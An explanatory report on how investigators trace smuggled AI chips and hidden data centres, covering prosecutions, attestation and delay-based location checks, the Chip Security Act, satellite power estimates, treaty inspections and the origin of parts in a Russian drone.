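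A third prosecution, over a plan to send servers to China through Thailand, also draws on messages. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, one defendant told another to delete any mention of China from a sales pitch. In a text message quoted in the complaint, he allegedly added, "We just talk about it, no one can hold it as evidence[] against us."

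That plan failed before any servers shipped. The defendants had allegedly ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in the name of a Thai company and paid more than $20 million. During a compliance review, one of them asked the seller to copy two colleagues on an email. The seller noticed that one colleague's company was in China and that nobody from the Thai company was on the email. The chip manufacturer then could not verify the Thai user, and the sale was never completed. Checking the customer worked here because nobody at the seller, as far as is alleged, was helping the buyers.

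Front companies can also be poorly disguised. In a Florida case, a firm called Janford Realtor bought the chips, though according to prosecutors it had never completed a property deal. Maruccia (2025), in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*, reports that the firm too allegedly relied on money wired from China. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* mentions a Bloomberg report on $300 million worth of chips that reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

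Crouse (2025), in *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips*, cites a Reuters report that American officials hid tracking devices in selected shipments, usually in the packaging and sometimes inside the servers. A tracker in the packaging is useless once a smuggler changes the box, as the logistics company in the Supermicro-linked case allegedly did. One inside the server may work for longer, until somebody finds it.

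Researchers without police powers can trace some of these routes from corporate and trade records. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that studies illicit networks, mapped purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia and the owners of a company that had imported $4.6 billion of chips. University purchases are unusually helpful because the buyer may also be the user. Investigators use similar sales records to trace parts found in weapons.

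None of this evidence led prosecutors to name a final user in Gatekeeper or the Supermicro-linked case. The Gatekeeper complaint alleges that employees of an unnamed Chinese AI company took part, but it does not establish that the company would have used the chips itself. Press reports identify Alibaba as a final user of Supermicro's servers, which Alibaba denies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.

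Prosecutors don't need to name the chips' user, because exporting the chips to China without a licence is an offence regardless of who uses them. Sometimes they name a buyer anyway. In October 2026 they charged a Californian, Greg Lui, with smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to buyers that allegedly included the Chinese government. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports the charges, which have not yet gone to trial.

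### Why a sticker is weak evidence

A serial number reliably identifies a machine only if it can't easily be moved to another one. Supermicro knew which numbers it had sold to Company-1, so an inspector could compare the stickers in the warehouse with the sales list and find a perfect match. But anyone with the original stickers could get the same result by putting them on dummy servers. If the stickers match in 99% of honest warehouses and 90% of dishonest ones, a match favors honesty by a likelihood ratio of only 1.1.

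Switching on a machine is a much better test, because a dummy doesn't work. An inspector wouldn't need to test all 2,107. If half were dummies, the chance that ten machines chosen at random would all be real is about one in a thousand. If only 5% were dummies, the inspector would need to test about 60 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The inspector has to choose the machines, because a host who chose them would offer ones that work.

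A working chip also has its own identifier, which software can read even after the labels are removed. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found thousands of these identifiers on the open internet. Operators had left a common Nvidia monitoring tool exposed, so anyone who queried it could see each chip's exact model and unique identifier. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) reports that 4,724 of the chips had network addresses in China, including 32 B300s, a recent model that needs an export licence.

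If Nvidia or a server maker recorded which identifier went into which server, investigators could use that record to find the first buyer and ask who has the server now. The network address is weaker evidence. Lava warned that traffic may pass through China while the chip is somewhere else, and that its findings did not establish any export violation. Other reporting connected the addresses to China Telecom, a state-owned carrier, but any of its customers could have been using them.

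Someone who controls a server can also write software that reports any identifier they choose. Firmware, the built-in software that starts a device, often stores a serial number, but a skilled technician may be able to rewrite firmware records or replace the circuit board that holds them.

Requests for repairs and updates could expose a smuggled machine, because the customer usually has to provide a serial number. But Gerut (2026) reports in *Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs* that Nvidia says it gives no service or support to diverted systems. This policy makes smuggled chips less attractive, but it also gives their owners a good reason never to contact Nvidia, so investigators probably lose some leads. Updates leave even less of a trace if an operator downloads them on another computer and transfers them to the smuggled machine.

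### Asking a chip to sign

Remote attestation addresses the problem of false reports from software. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside each chip, in a part designed never to reveal it, and issues a certificate for the matching public key.

1. The verifier sends the chip a challenge, a random number that nobody has used before.
2. The chip signs the challenge with its secret key, usually together with a description of its firmware.
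3. The verifier uses the public key to check the signature, and the certificate to check that the key belongs to a genuine chip.

An example with small numbers shows why the secret never has to leave the chip. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the secret is 7. The verifier sends the challenge 4. The chip raises it to the power of 7, which gives 16,384, divides by 33, and sends back the remainder, 16, as the signature. The verifier raises 16 to the power of 3, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, the original challenge. Anyone can do this check, but only someone who knows the 7 can produce the signature. An attacker could soon work out the secret from numbers this small, so real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, or other mathematics with the same property.

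The challenge is new each time, so a smuggler can't replay a recorded answer. A dummy server can't produce an answer, and a different genuine chip can't stand in for the missing one because it has a different key. Attestation can therefore show that a particular chip still exists and is running, even if somebody has replaced every label on the server.

A valid signature does not prove where the chip is. A small computer in the Southeast Asian warehouse could forward the challenge to the real chip in China and send back its valid signature. The only sign of this would be that the answer took too long.

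### Measuring distance by delay

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. A verifier can therefore turn the time a reply takes into a limit on how far away the chip is:

maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond

If the reply takes 1 millisecond, the signal spent at most half a millisecond travelling each way. The chip must be within 100 km.

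Suppose a company declares that its chips are in Kuala Lumpur, where the verifier has a trusted server. If a chip's reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 km of the server. A circle of that radius also includes Singapore and part of Sumatra, so one measurement may not show which country the chip is in. But it rules out Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, because a signal would need at least 25 milliseconds to get there and back. Measurements from several trusted servers give several circles, and the chip must be in the area where they overlap.

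A reply after 30 milliseconds is harder to interpret. The chip could be in Shenzhen, or in Kuala Lumpur on a slow or roundabout connection. Cables rarely run in straight lines, and equipment along the route adds delays. These delays make a chip seem farther away than it is, never closer. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that a chip is where its owner says, while a slow one is only a reason to investigate further.

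Signing also takes time. If the verifier allows 5 milliseconds for it and a smuggler finds a way to do it in 3, the chip will seem up to 200 km closer than it is. That error could matter near a border, but not between Malaysia and mainland China.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, compares delay-based location with GPS, which is far more precise but easier to fake, because a transmitter can imitate a satellite's signal but nobody can make light travel faster. A separate paper with the same title, which drew on interviews with seven professors, puts the median error of delay-based location at under 100 km, easily good enough to distinguish Kuala Lumpur from Shenzhen.

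Feldgoise and two colleagues at CSET compared five kinds of check: physical inspections, inspections by post, inspections by video, inventory software, and automatic location by satellite, network connections or signal delay. They assessed whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and signal delay met all four criteria. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and smuggling patterns. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay in any of them. CSET still recommends adding a small number of inspections, which makes sense because someone has to investigate the cause of a slow reply.

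The number of inspections needed depends on the number of false alarms. Suppose 1% of 100,000 chips have gone missing, every missing chip fails the check, and 2% of the others fail because of poor connections. The check would flag 1,000 missing chips and 1,980 others, so only about a third of the flagged chips would be missing. If the false alarms were concentrated in a few badly connected data centres, inspectors could clear many of them with a single visit.

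### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool for customers to monitor their chips, in December 2025. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), a Vietnamese report based on one in The Register, describes how the tool combines attestation with network delay. It collects each chip's temperature, power use, configuration and connection delay, signs the data using the certificate built into the chip, and sends it to Nvidia.

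On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. American export officials will be able to use it in audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool already covered more than 100,000 chips, and that Nvidia plans to inspect equipment after delivery but has not announced penalties for customers who refuse.

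While the tool was voluntary, it was a poor way to catch smugglers, who had no reason to install it. Requiring every chip sold to a neocloud to report makes a failure to report more informative, because a chip that never reports is either switched off, broken, badly connected or missing. But the requirement doesn't cover other buyers, so a front company could avoid it by claiming to be a different kind of business.

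The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would go further by having the Commerce Department require advanced AI chips sent abroad to have a way of detecting diversion. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Nvidia seems to have been less doubtful in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed the remark, so Foster is the only source for it. The company's own software is better evidence that some form of tracking works. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking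 Problem*, adds that developers have demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s, and IAPS concluded that software alone could track chips fairly cheaply.

By 4 December 2026 the bill was close to passing. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last senator whose approval it needed had agreed to include it in the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Support had grown after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly resigned in November over a relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore under criminal investigation for alleged smuggling. Megaspeed says it obeys export law.

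The Act would not necessarily require signal-delay checks. The version a House committee approved in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), allows several methods, including "periodic on-site audits", and gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose a requirement. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that predictable audits give a host time to prepare. The Supermicro-linked case supports her, since the alleged sticker-swapping took place just before an inspection the smugglers knew was coming. An audit under the Act would be more useful if inspectors arrived unannounced and had the chips sign a challenge.

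### Spoofing, privacy and security

A smuggler could use a virtual private network (VPN), which makes traffic seem to come from another place, to fool a test that looks up the network address, but not one that measures delay, because the detour makes the reply slower. A better attack would be to extract a chip's secret key and install it on an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur. That computer would then pass both the attestation and the delay check while the chip was in China. Extracting a key from well-designed hardware is difficult, and the smuggler would have to do it for each chip unless a design flaw exposed all the keys at once.

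Disconnecting the chips from the internet is much easier. Disconnected chips can't respond to any challenge, and a data centre can train a model without an outside connection. The check would reveal that thousands of chips had stopped responding, but not where they had gone. The sales records would show who had bought them.

Customers can reasonably object on privacy grounds, because the location of a company's chips is commercially sensitive and a competitor could infer from their power use how busy the company is. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the Act, replies that ping-based checks protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. That is a fair description of a simple delay check, which needs only a signature and a time. It is less convincing for Fleet Intelligence, which also sends temperatures, power use and configurations to Nvidia. A law could require only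 the delay check, or let an independent body run the trusted servers and report only which country each chip is in.

Software that reports on every chip is also a security risk, because it is worth attacking. Lava found a serious flaw in Nvidia's monitoring tool that let an outsider crash the monitoring without a password. Nvidia fixed the flaw. Operators can also restrict access to the tool, but some hadn't, which left thousands of chips visible. A location check can avoid part of this risk if it accepts only challenges and has no control over the chip's work.

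According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), the Act would let officials locate a diverted chip but not turn it off. Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before they could connect. The security objection to this bill is much stronger than the one to location checks, because someone who broke into the licensing system might be able to shut down data centres in many countries. Breaking into a location check would mostly reveal where the data centres are.

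### Where a chip is and who uses it

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location means little without context. A chip in Singapore could be running cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The article also argues that tracking isn't feasible at scale, which looks doubtful now that Nvidia tracks 100,000 chips. But it is correct about context, and better technology would not solve that problem. Avellar, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, accordingly treats a chip's location, its user and its use as separate things to verify.

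| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Serial-number sticker | Which number somebody attached | Whether it belongs to that machine |
| Sales records | The first buyer | Who has the chip now |
| Bank transfers | Which account paid | Whether the payer is the user |
| Attestation | That a particular chip is running | Where it is and who controls it |
| Signal delay | The area the chip is in | Which building it is in and who uses it |

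Renting is the simplest way to separate a chip's user from its location. A Chinese company can rent chips in a Malaysian data centre and train a model over the internet without moving any chips across a border. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* reports that the Commerce Department announced a rule in November 2026 to restrict such remote access. The same announcement extended licensing to advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the United States.

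If Company-1 had kept its servers in Southeast Asia and rented them to Chinese customers, the servers would have had the correct labels and their chips would have passed a delay check. An investigator would have needed the rental contracts, login records and payment records to find out who was using them, and the name on the contract might still have belonged to another front company.

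## Data centres that do not name their operator

When a sales trail ends at a front company, investigators can start instead from the building where the chips would run. A large data centre is hard to keep secret, but hiding who uses its computers is much easier.

### The compound near Yiwu

Bloomberg reporters went through investment approvals, tender documents and company filings to see which chips were planned for data centres in the deserts of western China. Bloomberg's *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips*, published in July 2025, reports that the projects' backers intended to install more than 115,000 H100s and H200s across some three dozen sites. The US government had not granted the licences needed to export these chips to China.

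Local governments in Xinjiang and neighbouring Qinghai approved 39 projects in the last quarter of 2024, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025). By June 2025, at least seven were under construction or had secured tenders for AI computing services. About 70% of the planned computing power was to go into one government-backed compound in Yiwu, a county in Xinjiang. Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* reports that Bloomberg confirmed a construction site on the outskirts of Yiwu.

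Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* puts the compound's total at about 80,500 chips. That figure is 70% of 115,000, and it holds only if all the sites would use a similar mix of chips.

The documents were detailed enough to identify some of the companies involved. Nyocor, an energy company from Tianjin, planned to install 625 servers with eight H100s each, starting with 250. The Decoder reports that Nyocor meant to lease the first batch to Infinigence AI, a company that wants to make computing power as widely available as electricity. That would make Nyocor the host and Infinigence the tenant, but Infinigence's customers might decide what the chips did, and even the complete project file would not have identified those customers.

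The documents also did not explain how anyone would get the chips. Eight data-centre operators in Yiwu ignored or declined Bloomberg's interview requests, or agreed and then cancelled at short notice. Bloomberg found no evidence that China had gathered 115,000 banned chips, that it could do so, or that smaller numbers had reached a central site.

A planning document is decent evidence of what a company wants, because naming a banned chip in an official filing is awkward and engineers have to design the power supply and cooling around particular hardware. But local authorities were offering free electricity quotas and operating subsidies, which gave applicants a reason to exaggerate. Nvidia also objected, telling Bloomberg that asking for restricted chips online falls far short of building a working data centre.

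American officials were sceptical too. Two former senior officials in the Biden administration estimated that China had around 25,000 banned chips, and people familiar with US investigations knew of no smuggling network that could deliver 100,000 to one place. Epoch AI's later estimate of smuggling makes the 25,000 figure look far too low and the Yiwu plan more believable, but it does not show that any chips reached Yiwu.

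### A serial number in a loan filing

In November 2026, Bloomberg found better evidence that chips had arrived at another site. Its report, carried by the Straits Times as *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, describes a Shanghai data centre called the Yangtze River Delta Project. Shanghai Shuoyao, a company active there, had borrowed 96 million yuan from a bank and offered a rack of Nvidia chips as collateral. The bank's filing included the rack's serial number, which reporters entered into a public warranty database. They learned that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer, had built the rack. The model name matched a GB300 NVL72, which holds 72 of Nvidia's most advanced chips and has never been legal to ship to China without a licence.

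A bank wants to be able to seize its collateral, so it has a reason to check that the rack exists, and a borrower who invents one risks an accusation of fraud. Nobody has the same reason to check a list of chips for a planned building. But a dishonest borrower could have copied the number from somebody else's rack, and the reporters do not seem to have seen the rack themselves.

Customs data also show that in May 2025 a second company at the site, Shanghai Kezhan, received an $11 million shipment from Malaysia. The paperwork described the goods as "storage chassis", but the product code was the one for computing servers. The price was $264,108 per unit, too much for a chassis and about right for a server full of H100s or H200s.

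These records identify the companies that held the hardware but not the smuggler, because Gigabyte refused to tell Bloomberg who had first bought the rack. The site has many links to Alice Huang, who founded Megaspeed, but Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed itself sent hardware there. The filings also don't show who rents the chips, and they cover only a tiny part of a site planned for 800,000 servers.

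The ratio of processing power to electricity in the construction plans is another clue. Bloomberg judged that Chinese chips could hardly deliver so much computing from the planned power supply. Analysts who work from satellite images start with the electricity and use the same relationship to estimate the chips.

### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI, the research group behind the smuggling estimate, also keeps a public database of large AI data centres. The group's *Methodology* names three features that together distinguish such a building from a factory or warehouse: cooling equipment, usually rectangular units with fans on top; a row of backup generators along the building; and an electrical substation nearby. A big building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center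 Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

Almost all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so the size of the cooling system indicates how much power the computers can draw. Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and built a model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its size and its fans. The calculation is

power for computing = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

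The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies.

Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers at a Google data centre in Omaha, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and its model predicted a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the site listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's standard conversions, that is 48,160 tons of cooling at 4,396 watts each, or 211.7 MW.

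Most estimates are less exact. The product specifications would allow errors of up to a factor of two in either direction. Where Epoch AI could compare the model's predictions with another figure, such as one based on a known number of chips, the predictions were between 77% and 118% of that figure. This range makes the model look slightly more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference figures. Epoch AI also found that 80% of its power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, which is a safer guide.

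Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin and calculated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

### From megawatts to chips

Suppose an analyst estimates that a site draws 100 MW, and that cooling and other overheads add 25% to what the computers use. The computers then get 100 ÷ 1.25 = 80 MW. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or about 1.3 kW with its share of the server. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the 1.3 kW figure to estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW. Networking equipment brings the total to perhaps 1.4 kW per chip. Dividing 80,000 kW by 1.4 kW gives about 57,000 chips.

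The table shows what happens if the computing power is wrong by Epoch AI's factor of 1.4 and the power per chip by an assumed factor of about 1.2.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power for computing | 57 MW | 80 MW | 112 MW |
| Power per chip | 1.7 kW | 1.4 kW | 1.2 kW |
| Number of chips | 34,000 | 57,000 | 93,000 |

Both errors have to push the same way to produce the low or high figure. If they are independent, they will often partly cancel out. Statisticians combine such errors by adding the squares of their logarithms:

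√((ln 1.4)² + (ln 1.2)²) = 0.38

This is a factor of about 1.47. If each original range covers 80% of cases, the combined 80% range is roughly 39,000 to 84,000 chips.

The estimate of 57,000 chips still assumes that the building is full. For Horinger in Inner Mongolia, where Huawei has a large data centre, Epoch AI multiplied the capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use in the area. The same correction would reduce the estimate here to about 43,000 chips.

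The type of chip matters just as much. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site's 170 MW supports the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, using Huawei's own chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that 237 MW supports the equivalent of 199,000 H100s, using Google's chips. An 80 MW site would therefore have the computing power of about 38,000 H100s with Huawei's mix of chips and 67,000 with Google's.

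Epoch AI usually can't see which chips are inside a data centre, so it infers them from what the site's owner is known to have bought. Using such an estimate as evidence of who owns the site would therefore be circular.

Horinger is a good test of the power estimates because the site has several kinds of equipment to measure. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports Epoch AI's estimates of 286 MW from the cooling equipment on four buildings, 304 MW from the substation and 230 MW from the backup generators. The highest is about a third above the lowest, which is reasonable agreement. But all three reflect the capacity the site was designed for, so they would all overstate the power use of a half-empty building.

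If the compound near Yiwu ever held 80,500 working H100s, it would be hard to miss, because at 1.4 kW each they would need 113 MW, or about 141 MW with overheads. If satellite images showed a finished building with cooling for only 10 MW, that would be strong evidence against the plan. Cooling for 141 MW would show that the site was prepared for a great many chips, which might be made by Nvidia or Huawei.

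### Heat, power, water and people

A finished building may stand idle for months. To tell whether buildings at Horinger were running, Epoch AI looked for water vapour above the cooling towers, cars parked in front, and the blurs of colour that turning fan blades leave in an image. In March 2026 one building had cooling towers but no vapour, and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch AI did not count it as running at full capacity until May.

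Thermal images can measure the heat more directly. In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, Satellite Vu advertises images with 3.5-metre resolution and claims they show when a site starts running, often days or weeks before any public announcement. The company sells the images, so its claims need checking against sites with known opening dates.

A data centre with a private power plant does not need a grid connection, but in the United States, gas turbines and diesel generators normally require air-quality permits. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, found that these permits often list the turbine models and their capacities, details that developers leave out of press releases. The applications can also include blueprints, the address and the name of the facility's owner. In many other countries, such documents are not online.

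High water use can point to a data centre that cools by evaporation. Evaporating a kilogram of water carries away about 2.4 megajoules of heat, so removing 100 MW this way would take around 3,600 tonnes of water a day. A supplier would notice that, especially in a desert. Low water use doesn't rule out a data centre, because many use air-cooled chillers instead.

Free, low-resolution images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are enough to show when builders clear the land and when the roofs go on. Analysts can also use satellite images to correct official timetables. The Federation of American Scientists compared company announcements with images of Khazna's data centre in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's in Memphis, and found inconsistencies.

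Job advertisements can narrow down which chips a data centre uses better than photographs of its roof can. Shanghai Shuoyao, for example, advertised for engineers to work on H100s and H200s at an office complex half a kilometre from the Yangtze River Delta Project, though the engineers might have worked on machines somewhere else.

### Clusters that someone is trying to hide

None of these owners had disguised their buildings. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well the same methods would work under an international agreement limiting AI, when a country might want to keep a cluster secret. It finds that detection depends mainly on size.

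| Computing power | Electricity | What is visible outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | About 10 MW | Cooling towers, which are unusual on such a small building |
| 1,000 H100s | About 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 H100s | About 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

A cluster of 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a small building with an array of cooling towers is worth investigating as a possible data centre.

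The 10 MW limit comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. Amazon's standard data centres are among the exceptions above 10 MW. They have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips.

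Electricity records also pick out sites that are not data centres. A data centre draws power steadily day and night, unlike an office, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, few enough that inspectors could plausibly check them all. For sites above 0.1 MW the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much electricity.

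Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that clusters of 10,000 H100s are mostly detectable if nobody is hiding them. If somebody is, they cannot rule out secret clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They do not give a percentage for the chance of finding a secret cluster.

Koopmanschap and Barten also counted chips to estimate how large a secret cluster could be. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. They expect that investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest, so a secret cluster could hardly be larger than that. This limit is very loose. The missing million probably belong to many small owners, and a chip on a known company's books may not be where the company says, as the dummy servers in the Supermicro-linked case allegedly showed.

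A state could make a cluster harder to find by building it underground, where the digging may look the same as work on a mine or a bunker, or by generating its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, enough for 100,000 H100s. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers clusters on the seabed, which inspectors would have to find by their heat, sound or appearance. It was unclear whether anyone could build one large enough to train a leading model.

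Data centres also become easier to hide as chips become more efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that chips' performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If that continued for five years, computing that now needs 130 MW would need about 12 MW, close to the limit for Clymer's classifier. The state would first have to obtain the newest chips, which an agreement would presumably try to prevent.

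Spreading the work over many small sites may be the most effective way to avoid detection, because each site can look like an ordinary business. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that developers are getting better at training models this way. It says that whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip will probably remain useful, since neither depends on the size of a building. Suppliers of specialised cooling and electrical equipment may also know of sites that cannot be identified from satellite images.

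Combining methods improves the chance of finding a site, but by less if the state can hide the site from some of them. Suppose satellite images, electricity records and informants would each find a particular site half the time. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If the state puts the site underground with its own generator, and this reduces the chance to 10% each for the images and the electricity records, the combined chance falls to 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5), or about 60%, most of which comes from the informants.

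Failing to find a cluster is therefore weak evidence that none exists, unless the cluster would be very large. Even among sites that nobody is hiding, Epoch AI estimates that its database covered only 46% of the world's AI computing power in December 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%.

### Whose data centre is it?

Investigators who have found a data centre may come across four different names, and news reports often treat any of them as the operator.

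| Party | Records that may name it | What the name leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Landowner | Land registers, tax agreements | Who is building there |
| Builder | Building permits, construction tenders | Who will own the chips |
| Chip owner | Purchase orders, customs data, loan filings | Who rents the chips |
| Tenant | Rental contracts, login and payment records | Whether the tenant resells the access |

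The landowner and the chip owner are both hosts, while the operator may be the tenant or one of the tenant's customers. For a company like Google, the names may all belong to one corporate group, but Epoch AI still marks Google DeepMind's use of the Omaha site as "speculative". At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI lists Oracle as the chip owner and OpenAI as the user. That arrangement is public because the companies announced it. Epoch AI says such deals are often secret, and that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it or how much of it they use.

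A photograph cannot show who is using a data centre's chips, because a chip gives off much the same heat whoever has rented it. A cloud data centre may have hundreds of tenants, who may be on another continent and may change from hour to hour. The cloud company has their accounts, payments and login addresses, but if its customer is a reseller like Infinigence, it may not know who the real users are.

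Governments lack this information too. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* reported in May 2026 that researchers knew fairly well how many chips China was making and buying, but not how much computing power it rented abroad. If the cloud companies kept track, they were not publishing the figure or, as far as the author knew, giving it to the US government. There was also no limit on how much a customer could rent. In November the Commerce Department announced its rule to restrict remote access, but a government can enforce a rule about Chinese customers only if someone can identify them.

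ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* had argued in April for a "know your customer" scheme, or something similar, for this reason. Banks already follow such rules, which require them to establish who is behind an account. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposed schemes for international control, and only two included identity checks for computing.

A scheme's usefulness would depend on how far down the chain it reaches. In Nyocor's project, checking the name on the account would have identified only Infinigence. Finding the operator would require rules that make resellers identify their own customers and keep the records. A front company with genuine registration papers could still pass, as Company-1 allegedly did for a time with Supermicro's compliance staff. But a cloud company can still compare what a customer says about itself with how it uses the chips. For example,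 a property firm that rents 5,000 chips for three months and uses them all at once is probably training a model for someone else.

### Declared clusters and inspectors

A host that agrees to inspection can provide evidence that no outsider could collect. Inspectors would start by comparing the building with its design documents, a practice that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests borrowing from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which uses it at nuclear facilities. The comparison could expose a hidden room of undeclared chips.

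Inspectors also need to know what the declared chips are doing, without reading every customer's private data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes doing this with hashes. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same code, and almost any change to the data gives a different one, but nobody can work out the data from the code.

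1. Devices on every cable between the cluster and the outside world copy the traffic and calculate its hashes.
2. The inspectors keep the hashes, while the host keeps the traffic itself.
3. Later, the inspectors choose some of the traffic, and the host has to hand it over to a secure facility.
4. The facility recalculates the hashes to make sure that the host has not altered anything, then checks whether the work was allowed.

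As with the dummy servers, random checks can catch occasional cheating. If a host does forbidden work in 1% of its hours and inspectors pick 300 hours at random, they have about a 95% chance of picking at least one of those hours. It is less certain that they would recognise the forbidden work, particularly if the customer has encrypted the traffic and the facility does not have the key.

A dishonest host could try to send information in ways that the hashes would not capture, such as tiny variations in the timing of messages. The proposal includes a gateway device to remove these signals. The device uses simple parts, such as passive splitters for optical fibre, so that neither side has to trust a processor the other supplied. Developing a demonstration model would cost roughly as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

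The gateway may not need to be perfect. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from MIRI, a research institute that favours strict limits on AI, calculates that a leak of 5,000 bits a second would take about three and a half years to carry out a model with 70 billion weights (560 billion bits at one byte per weight). Training a model across several sites would also be impossible at that speed. But the same leak could carry a page of text in about five seconds, enough for a password or an order to a hacking agent.

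Logging a declared cluster's network traffic could help inspectors establish who operates it, because they could compare the traffic with the host's list of customers. This requires the host's consent and a tap on every cable. A state could let inspectors into all its declared sites and pass every check while running a secret cluster elsewhere.

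## Captured drones and the origin of their parts

An inspector normally needs the owner's permission to enter a data centre, but anyone who recovers a crashed drone can take it apart. Many of the parts still carry their makers' names, but a company that made a motor or a camera may not know who put it in a weapon.

### Inside the V2U

In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, HUR, published its examination of the V2U, a Russian attack drone that explodes when it hits its target. HUR reported that the V2U can use AI to search for and choose targets. According to Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*, the drone has a wingspan of 1.2 metres and can fly for up to an hour at 60 km/h.

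The drone's computer is built around Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a compact module that can run an AI model on board. Militarnyi identifies the Chinese computer that holds the module as Leetop's A203, while Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) identifies it as the A603. HUR thinks the V2U navigates by comparing its camera's view with photographs of the terrain stored on a 128-gigabyte drive.

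| Part | Maker | Country |
|---|---|---|
| AI module | Nvidia | United States |
| Board for the module | Leetop | China |
| Motor | Shanghai Dualsky Models | China |
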